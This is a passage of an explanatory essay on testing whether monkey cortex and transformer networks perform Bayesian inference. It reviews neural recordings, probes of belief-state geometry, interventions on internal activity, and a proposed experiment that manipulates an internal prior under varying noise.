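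*Evidence accumulation occurs locally in the parietal cortex* reports a later experiment with a similar task. An early, brief part of the neurons' response reflected the conversion of what the animal saw into evidence, and a later, sustained part reflected the running total of that evidence. According to the paper, the simplest interpretation is that the area both evaluates the evidence and adds it up.

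These recordings are good evidence that neurons carry a quantity Bayes' rule needs. But a monkey that had learned to assign points to each shape and add them up would need the same quantity. The task also gave the monkeys no reason to expect red more than green beforehand, so it could not reveal a prior.

### A prior in the shape of a curve

Sohn, Narain and colleagues (2019) varied the prior in *Bayesian Computation through Cortical Latent Dynamics*. Two monkeys reproduced intervals between flashes. The intervals came from either a short range (480 to 800 ms) or a long range (800 to 1,200 ms). A cue showed which range applied, and the range changed about every four trials. The monkeys' answers shrank toward the mean of the current range, and more strongly in the long range. An interval of 800 ms belongs to both ranges, and the answers to it were biased in opposite directions depending on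 the range. The bias reversed immediately after each switch, so slow relearning can't explain it.

The team recorded from the dorsomedial frontal cortex, which is involved in timing movements. More than 60% of the neurons responded differently depending on the range. To study the neurons' joint activity, Sohn and colleagues treated each neuron's firing rate as a coordinate, so the activity at each moment is a point and the activity over time is a path. The path was curved during the part of the trial when the second flash could come.

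A curved path can produce shrinkage. If a point moves at constant speed around a semicircle of radius 1, its positions along the straight line between the two ends are −1, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1 at five evenly spaced moments from start to finish. The middle steps are 0.71 long and the outer ones 0.29, so a system that read elapsed time from this line would squeeze together the intervals near either end of the range, as the posterior-mean observer from the flash experiment does.

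Positions along the monkeys' own line matched the Bayesian curve fitted to their behaviour better than a straight line did, and positions along random directions did not show this pattern. After the second flash, the speed of the activity already reflected the bias. Sohn and colleagues also found that the recordings did not fit three other explanations for the shrinkage: changes in speed before the second flash, the brief response to that flash, and a variable threshold for starting the movement.

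On this account, the cue selects a path, and the path's shape encodes the prior. No group of neurons holds the prior as a separate distribution that the brain multiplies by a likelihood. This is close to Jazayeri and Shadlen's idea of a directly learned curve, with one curve for each range.

To test whether the curve causes the bias, Sohn and colleagues trained recurrent networks on the same task. The networks developed similar curved paths. The researchers paused a network just before the second flash, moved its activity along the line between the ends of the path, and let it continue. Squeezing the activity toward the middle by 40% increased the shrinkage, and squeezing it by 80% increased it more. Sliding the activity along the line made all the answers longer or shorter.

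The networks therefore use position along this line to set their answers. But squeezing the positions together also squeezes the answers together in a network that has no prior. If the answer depends linearly on position, a 40% squeeze multiplies the regression slope by 0.6, whatever the network was computing. The intervention changed the estimate after the prior had already affected it, so it does not test how the network combines a prior with evidence.

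### Belief states in transformers

Transformers pass information between layers through the residual stream, which holds a list of numbers for each position in the text. Every layer reads these numbers and adds to them. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for posteriors in this stream. They trained small transformers to predict symbols from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves randomly between hidden states and emits symbols.

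An ideal observer of such a process keeps a probability for every hidden state. If η is the current list of probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the chance of moving from each state to each other state while emitting the symbol x, then after seeing x

new η = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

This is Bayes' rule combined with the process's movement between hidden states. With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle. For one process, the possible beliefs form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear probe from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the correct beliefs, and the probe's outputs reproduced the fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the probe on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the probe placed every point in the middle of the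 triangle.

A transformer might match these beliefs only because it needs them for its next prediction, although different beliefs can give the same prediction. Suppose a process emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit (0 or 1), and repeats. Someone who starts watching at an unknown point and sees 0 and then 1 knows that the random digit comes next. Someone who sees 1 and then 0 knows that a fixed digit comes next, but not whether it is the 0 or the 1. Both give 0 a probability of 50% for the next digit, but they have different expectations about the digits after that.

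Shai and colleagues used a more complicated process with 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same next prediction. The distances between the transformer's internal states matched the distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched the distances between next predictions (R² = 0.31). The beliefs could be decoded only from all the layers together, not from the final layer alone. This is evidence that the network contains something close to a full posterior, though not that the network uses it. Output tests alone can't provide such evidence.

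In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) independently tested the idea on 15 small transformers and found a reason to be cautious about probes. The hidden process had four states, and its symbols revealed the current state clearly, moderately well or hardly at all. The transformers predicted almost as well as exact Bayesian inference. The table shows how far the beliefs recovered by probes were from the correct ones.

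| What the symbols reveal | Trained transformer | Untrained transformer | Last four symbols only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Some | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Little | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

A probe recovered the beliefs about as well from an untrained transformer as from a trained one, and better from a plain list of the last four symbols. The probe could compute the beliefs itself from recent symbols, which even a random network passes along. This doesn't refute Shai and colleagues, who used different processes and found a fractal that became sharper with training. But without such controls, a high probe score isn't enough to show that a network does Bayesian inference.

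Interventions in the same study gave better evidence. X sorted the transformers' activity into four clusters, one for each hidden state, and replaced the activity at one position with activity from another sequence. Replacements from a different cluster changed the output more than replacements from the same cluster. The gap was 0.227 when the symbols revealed a lot, 0.072 when they revealed some and 0.002 when they revealed little. We should expect a decline, because an observer who learns little from the symbols has beliefs that hardly vary, so swapping them should change little.

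*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) extends this work by examining how attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions, could update the beliefs. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches for similar patterns in large pretrained language models. A cluster of features can look like a set of beliefs just because each feature covers a different kind of context, so the paper also tests prediction and intervention. Both tests supported a belief interpretation in only one cluster.

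### Moving a belief by a known amount

*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) reports the closest match between an intervention and Bayes' rule. Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 transformers, each with 4,051 parameters, on shuffled groups of three symbols. One symbol, the parent, is plus or minus with equal probability. Each of the other two, its children, has the same sign as the parent with probability p, which is 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 depending on the set of symbols. With p = 0.8, seeing one plus child makes the parent 80% likely to be plus, and seeing two makes it 94% likely.

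For one set of symbols, training never included predicting the parent after both children. The transformers still made reasonable predictions in this case, but with too little confidence. Mohammadpour and Franke traced both the success and the underconfidence to the same mechanism. After attention, activity along one direction encoded only whether the evidence favored plus, minus or neither. A later rescaling step amplified this signal when there were two children, but amplified it too little for the combination left out of training.

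The researchers then pushed the activity along this direction by fixed amounts. If the direction encodes a belief about the parent, the push should change two predictions at once, one for the parent and one for the child that has not yet appeared. Bayes' rule links them:

2 × P(child is plus) − 1 = (2p − 1) × (2 × P(parent is plus) − 1)

With p = 0.8, a push that raises the parent's probability from 80% to 94% should raise the child's from 68% to 76%. The two predictions followed this relation across the range of pushes, most closely when p was 0.9. Small pushes are a weak test because almost any smooth rule that is right for the training cases will be nearly right between them. Larger pushes are a stronger test because they take the network beyond those cases.

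This experiment reads a belief from the network, shows that the network uses it, and predicts the size of the effect. Its main gap is that the parent was always equally likely to be plus or minus, so the transformers never had to represent different priors, and there was no shrinkage toward a prior to explain.

### Does removing the uncertainty axis do any harm?

A group of papers by Naman Agarwal, Siddhartha Dalal and Vishal Misra makes a broader claim that extends to ordinary language models. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* uses "wind tunnels", tasks for which researchers can calculate the exact posterior. Small transformers came within about a thousandth of a bit of that posterior. Simpler networks with the same capacity but no attention or memory had errors orders of magnitude larger.

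Inside these transformers, the group looked at value vectors, the information that attention passes from one position to another. In the last layer, a single direction accounted for 84% to 90% of the variance in these vectors. A vector's location along that direction tracked the prediction's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty.

In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) looked for the same pattern in language models trained on ordinary text. They compared prompts on mixed subjects with prompts on mathematics alone, expecting the narrower subject to bring out a simpler pattern.

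| Model | Variance along the top two directions, mixed prompts | Same, mathematics only |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Pythia-12B | about 19% | about 90% |
| Phi-2 | 60.6% | 63.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51.4% | 73.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 15–20% | about 80% |

The change was large in some models and almost absent in others. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that narrower prompts also use a narrower range of words, which could simplify the pattern without any inference. The figures may also be unreliable, because the paper gives the share of the top direction in Pythia-410M with mixed prompts as 79.6% in one place and 12% to 25% in another.

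In a further test, the prompts contained up to eight words labelled positive or negative, and the team calculated how uncertain a Bayesian would be after reading them, measured by the entropy of the posterior. The absolute correlation between this entropy and position along the main direction was 0.65 to 0.80, and shuffling the labels removed the pattern. But different posteriors can have the same entropy, as a 90% chance of "positive" and a 90% chance of "negative" do. Any system that makes sensible predictions, Bayesian or not, should also become less uncertain as consistent examples accumulate.

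Agarwal and colleagues then removed the entropy direction from Pythia-410M. Removing it at one layer reduced its correlation with the model's entropy from about 0.3 to nearly zero, while removing a random direction left the correlation largely intact. This drop is almost guaranteed, because the operation deletes the component that the correlation measures. The effect on behaviour is what matters, and removing the entropy direction did not consistently do more harm than removing a random one.

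Cutting the entropy direction at five layers at once lowered the correlation from 0.27 to 0.07. The match between the model's answers and the Bayesian ones changed by less than 1%, and cutting random directions slightly improved it. The team concludes that the entropy direction is a trace of the inference rather than its mechanism. The uncertainty the model uses may be spread over many other directions. Elsewhere in the paper, the team writes that it did not intervene on the geometry, which contradicts these experiments.

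Chlon and colleagues had more success looking for counts. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe could decode the number of successes and the number of trials in a sequence of zeros and ones almost perfectly (R² = 0.9998). Copying a small part of the activity from one prompt into another with different counts restored 85% to 88% of the difference between the model's preferences for the two symbols. Copying random parts restored none of it.

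The model therefore uses internal activity that encodes the counts. Bayesian inference requires these counts, but so does averaging the observed frequency with 0.5 or simply reporting that frequency. To tell these three rules apart, a researcher would have to change the encoded counts by known amounts and compare each new prediction with the result each rule would give.

Chlon and colleagues also found that the model's encoding of position is one cause of its sensitivity to the order of examples. Resetting the position numbers within each example cut this sensitivity about 21-fold, and the sensitivity vanished in small transformers they trained without any position encoding. A transformer may therefore fail the order test because of how it encodes position rather than because it combines evidence badly.

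### Testing an accurate system from the inside

Internal tests could in principle reveal a prior in a system whose answers don't shrink toward it. A network that reads precise labels might still encode the average length of each type of wood. But training does little to encourage this, so the network may not encode a prior at all. Changing the internal prior while the labels stay precise also wouldn't show whether the network is Bayesian, because even a Bayesian system's answers would barely change.

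A more decisive experiment would change the internal prior and also degrade the input. Suppose a network judges the lengths of oak and birch logs, which both average 50 cm but have standard deviations of 10 and 5 cm. A researcher finds activity that differs between the two kinds of log and copies it from a birch trial into an oak trial, leaving the evidence about length unchanged. If this activity sets the width of a prior, Bayes' rule gives the new slope at every noise level. If it only pulls the answers toward 50 cm, as in the recurrent networks, the slope should fall by the same proportion at every noise level.

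| Noise SD (cm) | Slope before the change | After, if the prior narrows to 5 cm | After, if the answers are squeezed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The explanations agree at a noise of 5 cm, so a researcher who tested only there would learn little. They disagree most at 0.1 cm, where a narrower prior should have almost no effect. Low-noise conditions are therefore a good way to rule out squeezing, even though they are useless for detecting shrinkage. Noisier conditions are still necessary, because activity that has no effect would also leave the slope at 1.00 when noise is low.

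None of the studies above changed an internal prior and then varied the noise. A study that did so would need to measure the noise separately and make sure that the network has information about it, as with the behavioural tests. Adding an arbitrary amount along a direction can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Copying activity from real birch trials makes this less likely.

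The experiment isn't possible in a network that has learned only 0.8x + 10, because it has no separate activity for the prior that a researcher could copy. But failing to find a prior would be weak evidence that a network has learned only this formula, since the prior could be somewhere the researcher didn't look.

A positive result could also come from a learned mapping that takes the type of wood and the quality of the label as inputs. Mixing oak and birch activity would make this explanation less likely, because the mixture could represent a prior width that never occurred in training. The researcher can't know that width in advance, but can infer it from the slope at one noise level and then predict the slopes at other levels. If the mixture gives a slope of 0.66 at a noise of 5 cm, the width is about 7 cm, and the slopes at 10 and 20 cm should be about 0.33 and 0.11.
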